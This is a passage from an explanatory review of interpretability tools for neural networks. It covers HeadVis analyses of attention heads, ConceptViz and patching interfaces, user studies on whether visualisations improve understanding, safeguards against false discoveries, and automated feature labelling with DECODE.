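To choose, a head computes a query vector at the current position q and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with the key at position k is the attention score s(q, k). A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

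share(q, k) = exp(s(q, k)) / Σₘ exp(s(q, m))

Scores of 3, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed the method that HeadVis uses to explain a score. Leaving aside normalisation and the effects of position, the score is

s(q, k) = x_q · Wx_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual stream at the two positions and W combines the head's query and key weights. An SAE rewrites each x as a sum of features, so the score also becomes a sum. Each pair of features, i at the query position and j at the key position, contributes

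fᵢ(q) × fⱼ(k) × (dᵢ · Wdⱼ)

Here f is a feature's activation and d is its direction. If the activations are 2 and 1.5 and the last factor is 0.8, the pair adds 2.4 to the score. Further terms cover the SAE's fixed offset and its reconstruction error. A query-key (QK) attribution lists these terms in order of size.

An output-value (OV) attribution explains what the head copies. Each term links a feature at the attended token to a feature in the head's output. The term is large when the first feature is strongly active, the head attends strongly to the token, and the head's weights map the first feature's direction onto the second's. HeadVis can compute both kinds of attribution for any pair of tokens, using a dictionary of 10 million features from a model related to the SAE.

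### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They began with induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally" and copies it as the next word.

The opening view in HeadVis is a scatter plot with one dot for each head. The user chooses what the axes show, for example the layer and the induction score, which is a head's average attention in cases of exact repetition. The team used this view to find several induction heads.

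For one of them, the attention view showed a passage of verse with each token coloured by the largest share of attention it paid to any other token. Hovering over "I'm" showed attention to the token after an earlier "I'm", as expected. But the strongest colour was on "gleam", which had not appeared before. It attended to the line break after "dream".

The QK attribution showed why. A feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line had matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head matches by sound. The OV attribution showed that it then copied the line break itself, as an ordinary induction head would.

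The induction score counts only exact repetition, so it is poor at finding heads that match more loosely. Luger and colleagues found some that match words across languages, opposites, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

### A head with three jobs

Earlier Anthropic research had identified a head in an early layer that attends from one line break to the previous one and helps measure the width of a line of text. When Luger and colleagues looked at its attention patterns on ordinary text, they saw that it also attended between the parts of split numbers and long words. For instance, Claude's tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attended from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attended from "ability" to "interpret".

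These three behaviours could still have been a single one within the head, because different tokens can produce similar activations. The team checked with HeadVis's PCA view, which projects the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output is largest. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The colours in the plots came from simple rules about the tokens that the projection did not use, so their agreement with the clusters is evidence that the behaviours are distinct.

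Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them. The directions in which activations vary most may have little effect on the attention score. A more direct test, which they have not done, would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check that together they reproduce the original head.

The attention patterns and attributions also did not reveal the full limits of the head's behaviour with years. When the team tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokeniser splits every year up to 1999 in the same way. Luger and colleagues do not explain why the limit comes before 1999.

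A head can have several jobs without superposition because it can write the result of each job in a different direction, which later layers can distinguish. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. The team doesn't know whether the line-width head involves superposition.

### A head that PCA does not separate

The third head helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions, such as the one about the end of the Second World War that the original attribution graph left unexplained. Using QK attributions, Kamath and colleagues found that a "correct answer" feature on option B, 1945, matched a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Weakening the "correct answer" feature on B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer. Error nodes partly hid how the model computed this feature.

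HeadVis showed that answering multiple-choice questions is only a small part of what the head does. None of the head's top-activating examples was a multiple-choice question, and its attention patterns gave only a vague idea of its function. The PCA view, which had worked well for the line-width head, showed one continuous cloud.

The attributions were more useful. The team looked at a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head attended from a position where the model was about to produce a certain kind of content to a token the model had marked as relevant, and copied the information there. But the features were completely different in the three cases, so it was unclear whether this was one behaviour or several with a similar form.

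Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature and others through the head's key weights. Several features that are almost at right angles in the residual stream then pointed in similar directions. This can happen because the weights discard some differences. If they add two coordinates, for example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become 1. The features that ended up closest to "correct answer" also marked relevant content, but not specifically in multiple-choice questions. When the team did the same for the line-width head's behaviour with years, the closest features were all about years.

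Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. The description "relevant content" is so broad that almost any example might seem to fit it.

### A head that suppresses matching pairs

Luger and colleagues only partly understand the fourth head, which is in a middle layer. They reached their main finding in five steps:

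1. HeadVis's lists of the tokens with the highest average attention contained mostly places, along with some people and teams.
2. In an example from the data set, "Knicks" attended to "Kidd" but "Nets" did not, even though the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets.
3. The team typed in sentences of their own. "Madrid" attended to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and "Europe" attended to Zambia, the only country in a list that was not European.
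4. They generated 185 sentences that named five cities and stated that all were in a certain country, although one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. If attention were random, this would happen about 20 per cent of the time.
5. They compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the average of each. The mean cosine similarity was −0.47 between a country and its own cities and +0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a mean similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the relationship.

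The head lowers the scores of matching cities, and softmax shifts the attention to whatever is left. The value of +0.01 suggests that the head doesn't also raise the scores of foreign cities. If four matching cities have scores of −2 and the foreign city has a score of 0, the foreign city gets 65 per cent of the five cities' combined attention.

The team then returned to a puzzling example in which "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to the word "a" in a remark about having had a real laugh. The QK attribution showed an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" interacting with a Zambian feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, so Ivory Coast was the odd one out.

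Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so most of the drop from 0.87 happens with other countries too. The fairer comparison is between 0.27 and 0.08, which still supports the idea of suppression, but less strongly.

Another view, which ranks all the model's heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, explained how a Zambian feature came to be on the word "a". An earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit organisation, and its OV attribution showed that it wrote the same Zambian features that the later head read.

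Many other examples remain unclear. Some don't involve places at all, and in others the head attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. The direction of attention also varies: it went from the country to the outsider in the test sentences, but from the outsider in the text about Zambia. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated one part of what the head does with places.

### What views of single pairs cannot show

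A QK attribution explains the score for one pair of tokens, but the share of attention depends on all the scores. In the example with five cities, the foreign city has a score of 0 but receives 65 per cent of the attention because of the other four scores, which its attribution doesn't cover. Kamath and colleagues can also compute attributions for those scores, but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter.

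A head could also follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. Luger and colleagues do not know how common such rules are, because they studied one pair at a time.

Looking at one head at a time has a similar weakness. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues removed features for the names of aunts and uncles from the keys of selected heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt, but only when they changed between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. This suggests that other heads compensate when some stop attending, so a head may matter even if a user disables it and sees no effect. Some behaviours may also be spread over several heads that make little sense individually, though Luger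 and colleagues have no confirmed example.

In June 2026, Lin and Chanin announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (2026) that Neuronpedia had added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so more people can now examine individual heads. Users can rank a model's heads by precomputed measures. Lin and Chanin used one of these, the induction score, to search the 192 heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B and found one that repeats a beetle's name, *Glenea anticepunctata*, from earlier in a text.

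All these pages, including those for chat models, use passages from the Pile, so they may not show how a head behaves in a conversation. Anthropic's open-source version also lacks the view that ranks heads for a chosen pair of tokens, which was used for the last step in the Zambian example.

### ConceptViz: finding, interpreting and validating a feature

HeadVis users start with a head and try to work out what it does, whereas *ConceptViz* users start with a concept and look for an SAE feature that represents it. *ConceptViz* covers Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features for each of 26 layers. Its six linked views guide the user through three stages.

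ConceptViz first helps the user find a promising layer. The user types a concept, and GPT-4o suggests clearer wordings. ConceptViz then compares the concept with the AI-written explanation of every feature and counts how many of the closest 10, 100 and 1,000 features belong to each layer. It ranks the layers on each count and averages each layer's three ranks.

The user then interprets individual features. A map shows the layer's features, with a red pin for the concept. Selecting a feature opens a plot of sample passages, which the tool ranks both by how strongly they activate the feature and by how close they are in meaning to its explanation. If the explanation is good, the passages lie near the diagonal. A passage that activates the feature strongly but has little to do with the explanation shows that the explanation is incomplete.

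To validate the interpretation, the user can type new text and see where the feature is active. The user can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the layer's activations x as the model writes:

x ← x + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature's influence and a negative one suppresses it. The tool shows the outputs for several values of α together.

In one example, an expert searched for "plant" and found a feature in layer 4 with the explanation "references to plants and plant-related topics". One passage was far from the diagonal because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The explanation had missed that the feature evidently responds to the word itself as well as to its botanical meaning. The expert then steered the model as it continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. Strengthening the feature produced more text about plants, and suppressing it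 produced more about surroundings and feelings. Since a garden already makes plants a likely topic, steering an unrelated feature by the same amount for comparison would have made the test stronger.

In another example, an expert compared two features that were both active on superhero names. Their activations on new text showed that one responded to heroes in general, while the other responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend.

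The developers tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students who had worked on language models and knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, the students spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and another 20 exploring a concept of their own choice. They then rated ten statements about the tool on a five-point scale. Average ratings ranged from 4.33, for being easy to learn, to 4.67, for the workflow and for wanting to use the tool again. One student said that steering could take several attempts to produce anything useful.

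The study shows that the students liked the tool, but not that they understood features better than they would have with ordinary dashboards. It had no comparison tool, and the developers report ratings and comments instead of how often the students found the right feature. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From Attribution to Action* that the study did not examine how steering affected the students' understanding or trust.

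### Changing the model from inside the interface

Labarta and colleagues studied this question with SemanticLens, a tool for investigating image models. It lists the SAE features that contributed most to a prediction, with a slider for each. The slider sets a value m between −1 and 1, which changes the feature's activation from a to a(1 + m), so the user can switch the feature off, double it or choose anything in between.

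Eight machine learning researchers and engineers were interviewed while investigating two problems in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one, words written on a picture misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. The participants had only the list of features at first and received the sliders later.

With the sliders, all eight participants began to test their ideas by changing the model. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded, not just on whether an explanation sounded plausible. Seven relied mostly on suppressing features. Because everyone received the sliders second, practice may account for some of these changes.

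All eight participants corrected both problems, although one had not recognised that written words were misleading the model. Someone can therefore fix a prediction by switching features off until it changes, without understanding what went wrong. Participants warned that a change might have side effects, and that a correction for one image might not work on others.

PatchLens offers a different intervention, activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. It displays a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the words closest to the model's state at that point, according to the logit lens. In one example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The user then takes a cell for the word "Tower" from a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower and drags it onto the same layer of the Colosseum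 grid, which changes the model's answer to "Paris".

A patched activation comes from a real prompt, whereas steering can push a feature to levels the model never reaches by itself. But one successful patch shows only that this activation was enough to change this answer. Researchers normally repeat the test across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts, while a user who tries cells until the answer changes may remember only the one that worked.

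Lincroft and colleagues added patching after a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on their own prompts. Several students wanted a way to test whether the model used what the display showed. The team later compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer in a study of 61 non-experts. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The study was inconclusive on whether either group learned more.

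## Experiments on whether visualisation improves understanding

People can like a visualisation tool, find it easy to use and feel that they understand the network better, yet still be unable to predict what the network will do. Many studies measure satisfaction, ease of use or perceived understanding, and draw conclusions about whether people can predict the network's behaviour.

Researchers usually measure whether people like a tool by asking if they enjoyed it or would use it again. For ease of use, many use the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, on which 68 is a common benchmark. They measure the feeling of understanding by having people rate how well they could explain a topic. Measuring how well people can predict a network's output requires a test. In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation,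 they see an input with its output, then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

### What a prediction test needs

A test of prediction needs a comparison group, inputs whose explanations participants haven't seen, and a known right answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) shows why each matters.

A high score for predicting a model's output may only show that the task is easy, unless it is compared with a score obtained without explanations. Hase and Bansal's participants saw examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. Before seeing any explanations, they were right 63 per cent of the time for film reviews and 71 per cent for a table of personal data. The inputs must be new because some explanations reveal the model's prediction. LIME, for instance, estimates how much each word or variable contributed to the prediction,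 but it also lists the predicted probability.

Participants can also score well by classifying the inputs themselves. If a model classifies 90 per cent of reviews correctly, someone who judges the reviews accurately and ignores the model will predict about 90 per cent of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong, so that this strategy would score only 50 per cent.

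"Evaluating Explainable AI: Which Algorithmic Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?" tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, who gave more than 2,100 responses. LIME raised participants' accuracy in predicting the model's output on tabular data by 11 percentage points. A method that compares each input with a similar known case raised their accuracy in counterfactual simulation, which means predicting the model's output after the input is changed, by 10 points. No other improvement was statistically significant. The paper reports 20 comparisons, so one would be expected to look significant at the 5 per cent level even if no explanation helped. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them. They rated a combination of several methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

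Visual explanations have not clearly done better. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues of a model that answers questions about images. Highlighting the parts of the image that mattered to the model did not help people predict its answers. According to Hase and Bansal, the study tested people on the same items that the explanations covered, which should have made the task easier.

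Researchers can use a model's output to check whether people predicted its behaviour correctly, but not whether they understood the reason for it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing both the data and the rule for classifying it. Their 200 participants saw line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a highlighted region that supposedly showed what the AI had used. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Depending on the group, the highlighted region overlapped by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent with the region the AI had actually used.

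Participants predicted the classes less accurately when the highlighting was 70 or 55 per cent accurate than when it was 100 per cent accurate, while the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some predicted the classes accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so predicting correctly doesn't guarantee understanding the mechanism. The experiment had no group without highlighting, so it shows the effect of making an explanation worse, not of adding one.

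Participants' own ratings matched their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. Displays in interpretability are usually approximate. An SAE, for example, leaves out part of the activations, and an attribution graph leaves out most of the connections. Researchers may therefore be poor judges of how well such displays inform them.

### The critique of visualisation for machine learning

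Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, asked whether papers on visualisation tools for machine learning support the claims they make. They collected 414 papers published between 2010 and 2022, found 76 that presented an interactive tool for improving models and included some form of evaluation, and read 52 of these closely. ActiVis and Summit were in the sample.

In about three-quarters of the papers, experts helped decide what the tool should do. These early studies had 2 to 20 participants, and in three papers the experts were the authors themselves. In several papers, the experts who advised on the design also evaluated the tool. The range of data was also narrow, with nine papers using ImageNet, seven using CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small images) and six using MNIST (handwritten digits). Researchers know these data sets so well that a new tool may only show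 patterns they already expect.

All 52 papers supported their tool with case studies, usually between one and three. The counts shrink as the evidence gets closer to an actual improvement:

| What the paper reported | Papers out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A case study | 52 |
| An action that someone actually took after using the tool | 27 |
| Such an action by an expert, not only by the authors | 15 |
| The effect of an action on the model or its training | 19 |
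| A measurement of how well users performed | 8 |

A case study can show that a visualisation tool helped someone once. Many papers claimed that human insight from such tools improves machine learning in general. Supporting that claim would require more cases and a comparison with what experts do without the tool. In a Stanford HAI article, *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023), Subramonyam says the papers make these claims "without acknowledging their limitations and constraints".

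The critique is limited because its two researchers coded only five papers together and then divided the rest, so most papers had a single coder. Its sample also ends before most tools for exploring language model features appeared. The pattern has continued in some of those tools, including Concept Explorer and SAE Semantic Explorer, where the evidence consists of examples that the developers chose.

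One reply is that many of these papers are design studies, in which researchers work with experts on a real problem, build a tool for it and reflect on what they learned. Subramonyam and Hullman accept that rigour means something different in such work and that it may be too early to expect results that generalise. Case studies with experts can also examine problems that a short experiment can't. Few people can interpret an attention head, and those who can may need days with a tool, so a 20-minute task for students would test something else.

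This defence works better for discoveries than for tools. Researchers using HeadVis found a head that attends to the odd one out in a list of places, then checked the finding on 185 new sentences, so the result doesn't depend on how they came across it. But one successful investigation can't show whether HeadVis helps researchers find such things faster than a plain list of examples would.

### Filtering, overlays and counterfactuals

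The case for these tools rests partly on what interaction adds to a static picture. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) studied this with explanations of how a model identifies birds. Their 24 participants had varying knowledge of machine learning and birds, and all had academic or research affiliations.

Each participant used 12 mock-up explanations in a session of about an hour and a half. There were three types: a heatmap over the photograph, a bar chart of concepts such as wing colour, and a set of image regions resembling parts of known birds. Each type came in four versions:

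- The static version could not be changed.
- Filtering let the user hide less important parts with a slider.
- Overlays named a part of the bird, or marked where it was, when the user pointed at it.
- Counterfactuals let the user change up to six parts of the bird, such as the colour of its wings, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

Twelve participants said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming, and eighteen liked the overlays. Participants rated the overlays easiest for connecting regions of the photograph with named parts, and preferred them to the static and counterfactual versions.

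Participants had the most trouble with counterfactuals. Two options for each of six parts make 64 possible birds, and one edit could change several things at once. Twelve participants found this overwhelming, and 11 had difficulty separating the effects of different edits. To manage this, most changed one part at a time and restored it before trying the next. They did so in 61 of 72 trials. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend building this restriction into the tool, along with a smaller set of edits and a default view that is useful without interaction.

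Counterfactuals were also the only version that let people test an idea. The static bar charts confused 16 participants, and six of them corrected their reading by editing the bird and watching how the bars changed. Twenty participants said that counterfactuals helped them understand the model's reasoning more broadly. Yet ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions. The study did not test whether participants could predict a model's answers, so it shows which controls people found helpful but not whether any of them improved understanding.

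### Trust without accuracy

An explanation can make people trust a model's answer without helping them judge whether it is right. *HIVE* (2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers, including heatmaps and comparisons with known examples, with people recruited online. Participants generally believed a prediction was correct when it came with an explanation. The paper attributes this partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

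Lincroft and colleagues collect several earlier findings. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some heatmaps look much the same whether or not the model has learned anything. Schuff and colleagues showed that people treat highlighted parts of an input as causes even when the model does not rely on them. Training in machine learning does not seem to prevent such mistakes, since Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists also trusted interpretability tools too much and used them for purposes the methods could not support.

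The effect isn't universal. Baer and colleagues review studies in which explanations reduced excessive reliance on AI, and others in which nonsensical explanations lowered trust. They also describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds less accurately when the AI's explanations were incorrect, with the largest drop among non-experts.

Teaching people how models work does not reliably help either. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave people a short lesson on how a chatbot works and where it fails. According to Lincroft and colleagues, the participants accepted wrong recommendations as often as before and ignored correct ones more often. But after a two-hour workshop studied by Clerc and colleagues (2026), participants judged a chatbot's responses more accurately. The lesson and the workshop differed in length and content, so it is unclear what explains the different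 results.

### Teaching tools

Tools for learners have received more controlled testing than tools for researchers, because learners' answers can be checked against known ones. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that animates each step of GPT-2's calculation. The tool has had more than 490,000 users, and the 2026 version of the paper compares it with a popular blog post and a video series.

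Participants who knew little about generative AI were randomly assigned to use one of the three resources for up to 45 minutes, then answered seven multiple-choice questions without access to the material. Users of the tool answered 73.3 per cent correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. People who watched the videos and people who used the tool felt they understood the subject about equally well, although the video group scored lower. The tool's advantage was clearest on topics where users could change something, such as how the model chooses among possible next words.

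Cho and colleagues began with 128 people and excluded 38, mainly for failing simple questions about their resource or spending too little time on it. Removing people after they have used different resources can make the groups less comparable, for example if confused users give up on one resource more often than on another. The researchers didn't test participants beforehand or some weeks later. The test questions also covered how transformers are built, so a high score doesn't mean someone can predict what a transformer will do.

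One experiment compared PatchLens, the activation-patching tool, with Transformer Explainer. PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. A quarter of the gap came from one question that used the word "weights", which the PatchLens lessons did not teach.

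PatchLens users found their tool less mentally demanding and rated their own understanding slightly higher, 3.45 against 3.30 out of 5, but their scores were, if anything, lower. From the ratings alone, researchers might have concluded that PatchLens taught more.

*ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows how a transformer classifies an image. Six computer science students, five of whom already knew about transformers, gave it an average usability score of 90.42. Five of the six said it helped them see how parts of an image attend to one another. The study did not test the students' knowledge or compare the tool with another.

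NeuroViz animates the training of a small network, with green pulses for the forward calculation and red ones for the error signals that adjust the weights. Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) had 31 graduate students try it and six other tools for five to seven minutes each. NeuroViz had the highest usability score (80.97), but did not score significantly higher than TensorFlow Playground (77.82), an older site for training small networks. The tools explain different kinds of network, so some of the differences in score may reflect how hard each kind is to understand.

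The NeuroViz paper also reports that over 70 per cent of participants came to see neural networks as more transparent. The percentage is based on the 26 people who gave a clear answer, 19 of whom said this. Those 19 were 61 per cent of all 31 participants, and they were asked about the seven tools together. NeuroViz received the highest trust rating, but the study did not test what people learned, so it is unclear whether that trust was justified.

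| Tool | Participants | Compared with | Test of knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Explainer | 90 non-experts | Blog post and videos | 7 questions | 73.3 per cent correct, better than both |
| PatchLens | 61 non-experts | Transformer Explainer | 13 questions | 57 against 67 per cent correct, inconclusive |
| ViT-Explainer | 6 students | Nothing | None | Usability 90.42 |
| NeuroViz | 31 graduate students | Six other tools | None | Usability 80.97, similar to the best rival |

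The usability scores in the table are not a sound basis for ranking tools across studies. Transformer Explainer scored only 66.85 in the NeuroViz study, yet it has the best evidence that people learn from it.

Learners may benefit from building a model as well as looking at one. Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, had 162 students on an introductory programming course train a small language model in their browsers. Before and after the activity, the students explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. Their later explanations relied less on human-like motives and more on the training data and the model. Some of the change could come from answering the same question twice.

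Interactive material does not always improve understanding. Lincroft and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that compared interactive articles on four topics with static versions and with no lesson. The interactive articles improved understanding of three topics, but scores on the fourth, language models, fell in every group. Because this included the group that had no lesson, the articles probably did not cause the drop.

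### From learners to researchers

Most of these tools use small or simplified models. ViT-Explainer divides an image into only nine patches so that the attention table fits on the screen, and its developers warn that attention may behave differently at normal resolution. NeuroViz trains networks on small tables of data, such as four measurements of iris flowers. The exception is PatchLens, whose participants worked with a 70-billion-parameter model.

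The main obstacle to applying the results to researchers is probably the kind of question they ask, rather than model size. A teacher can mark a learner's answers, but a researcher is usually looking for something nobody knows. In the workshop that led to PatchLens, for example, nine of the ten philosophy students who finished saw something potentially interesting in their own prompts. One gave a Llama model a list of pairs such as "king: queen" that ended with "pilot:". The word "steward" ranked highly in the middle layers before the model predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student suspected a gender stereotype but did not know how to draw a general conclusion from one prompt.

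Researchers are better than beginners at designing the further experiments needed to test such a hunch, so they are less likely to stop at a single striking prompt. This difference also means that a tool's effect on beginners is weak evidence of its effect on researchers. A display that teaches what attention is does not help someone who already knows, and a dense display such as HeadVis would be useless to most beginners.

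The gap between confidence and accuracy is more likely to generalise. It appeared in video viewers with little knowledge of AI and in Hase and Bansal's trained students, and Kaur and colleagues observed something similar in data scientists. In the tests of synthetic images, people who knew about image networks were no better than others at predicting responses.

A direct test, which none of the experiments described here ran, would use a large model with a planted fault. Half of the researchers would investigate the model with a visual tool and half with ordinary prompting and search, and both groups would then predict its behaviour on new prompts.

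### False discoveries in free exploration

The more views of a network a researcher explores, the more likely it is that at least one will show a striking pattern by chance. If each of 20 independent views has a 5 per cent chance of showing such a pattern, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. With 100 views, it is over 99 per cent. If the researcher publishes only the striking view, readers can't tell how many views came before it.

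Interactive tools make this worse because changing a view takes seconds and leaves no record. Every new threshold, group or projection setting is another attempt, even if the user doesn't think of it as one. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers generally did not report how long it took to find their examples. One exception was the paper on LSTMVis, a tool for an older type of language model, whose developers said they had explored many possibilities before choosing which to present. Panigrahi and colleagues similarly warn that people using counterfactuals may keep editing an image until the explanation agrees with what they already believed.

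The standard protection is to set some data aside before exploring. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs at random into one set for exploration and one for testing.
2. Explore the first set freely, in as many views as seem useful.
3. Write down a specific claim and the result that would count against it.
4. Check the claim once on the second set.

An accidental pattern is unlikely to recur in the second set, so a false claim would pass a test at the 5 per cent level only about once in 20 times, however many views the researcher examined first. Testing many claims weakens this protection. With ten false claims, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. Requiring each to pass at the 0.5 per cent level reduces this to about 5 per cent. A researcher who revises a claim after seeing the test results needs new data to test it, because the second set has now influenced the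 claim.

Step 3 is hard because many things people notice in a picture are too vague to test. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds et al., 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to turn such remarks into checkable claims. In one example, a user looks at a scatter plot for a model that predicts the progression of diabetes and writes that blood pressure raises the prediction for most patients. The tool restates this as a comparison between the number of patients whose prediction is raised by blood pressure and the number whose prediction is lowered by it. It then draws a second plot that makes the two numbers easy to compare, and this plot shows that the claim is false.

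In a trial with 25 people, those who had missed an error in the original plot noticed it 56 per cent of the time after seeing the new one. The trial had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have noticed the error anyway on a second look. Because both plots use the same data, the second can correct a misreading but can't show that a pattern in the data arose by chance.

Even a properly held-out set can't show whether a claim holds for other kinds of data if it comes from the same source as the exploration set. As with BERT's neurons, a claim based on Wikipedia could pass a test on other Wikipedia sentences but fail on novels. Subramonyam and Hullman found only a couple of papers that checked whether an insight was robust. One was about Perturber, a tool whose developers tested whether users' insights held for other inputs and model architectures.

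## Automated interpretation and the remaining work for visualisation

A held-out test needs a specific claim about each feature, and a large dictionary has millions of features. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled SAE features by hand, taking an average of 47 seconds per feature or pair of features. At that rate, one person would need about 390,000 hours, or almost 200 working years, to label the 30 million features in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers therefore rely on automated interpretation, in which AI models describe the parts of a network and test the descriptions.

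### Describing a unit and scoring the description

The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. Run the network over a large collection of text and save passages that activate the unit, with the activation on each token.
2. Give some of these passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description and some new passages to another language model, which predicts the unit's activations without seeing the real ones.
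4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

A common score for step 4 is the correlation between the two:

ρ = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)²]

Here aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their means. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction with no linear relation to the real activations scores 0.

The made-up football neuron from earlier shows how a plausible description can get a misleading score. Its activation was about 8 or 9 on three football sentences, about 4 on four cooking sentences and close to 0 on three others. Suppose the explainer sees only the top examples and writes "football". The second model then predicts 9 for every football sentence and 0 for everything else. On the football sentences and the three unrelated ones, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is above 0.99.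 The description is wrong about all four cooking sentences, but adding them lowers the correlation only to 0.86, because the largest activations dominate the sums. If each non-football sentence occurred ten times, as it might in ordinary text, the correlation would be 0.54.

Predicting a number for every token also takes a lot of computation. Paulo and colleagues introduced five other scoring methods, and DECODE uses three of them:

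- For the detection score, a model picks out the activating passages, as in the test described earlier.
- For the fuzzing score, a model sees activating passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active.
- For the embedding score, a program turns the description and the passages into vectors. The score is the share of cases in which an activating passage is closer to the description than a non-activating one.

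Guessing gives 0.5 on each. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, the "football" description would score 1 on detection if the activating passages came from the top of the neuron's range, and 0.5 if they came from the middle, where they are all about cooking. A detection test could also expose labels like those in Concept Explorer that describe angle brackets added by the prompt, because the original passages don't contain them.

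### DECODE: finding out what went wrong

A low score can mean that the description is poor, or that the feature has no clear pattern to describe. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool that helps experts tell these cases apart. It sorts features into those with good descriptions and four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | The SAE |
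| Noisy activation | The feature's examples have no coherent pattern | The SAE |
| Missed syntax | The description leaves out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | The explainer |
| Missed context | The description leaves out a shared topic, field or tone | The explainer |

The source of an error matters because a better prompt for the explainer can't fix a bad SAE, and retraining the SAE is wasted effort if only the descriptions are wrong.

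Kim and colleagues applied DECODE to 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has 20 example passages, five from each quarter of its activation range, and descriptions from three different language models. Agreement between the models serves as a sign of reliability, much as researchers who code interviews compare their codes. DECODE splits the descriptions into phrases and groups those with similar meanings. Each phrase gets a weight of 1 divided by the number of phrases in its description, so that a long description doesn't count for more than a short one. With three explainers, the agreement score is

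S = ⅓ Σₖ [(Eₖ − 1) / 2] × Wₖ

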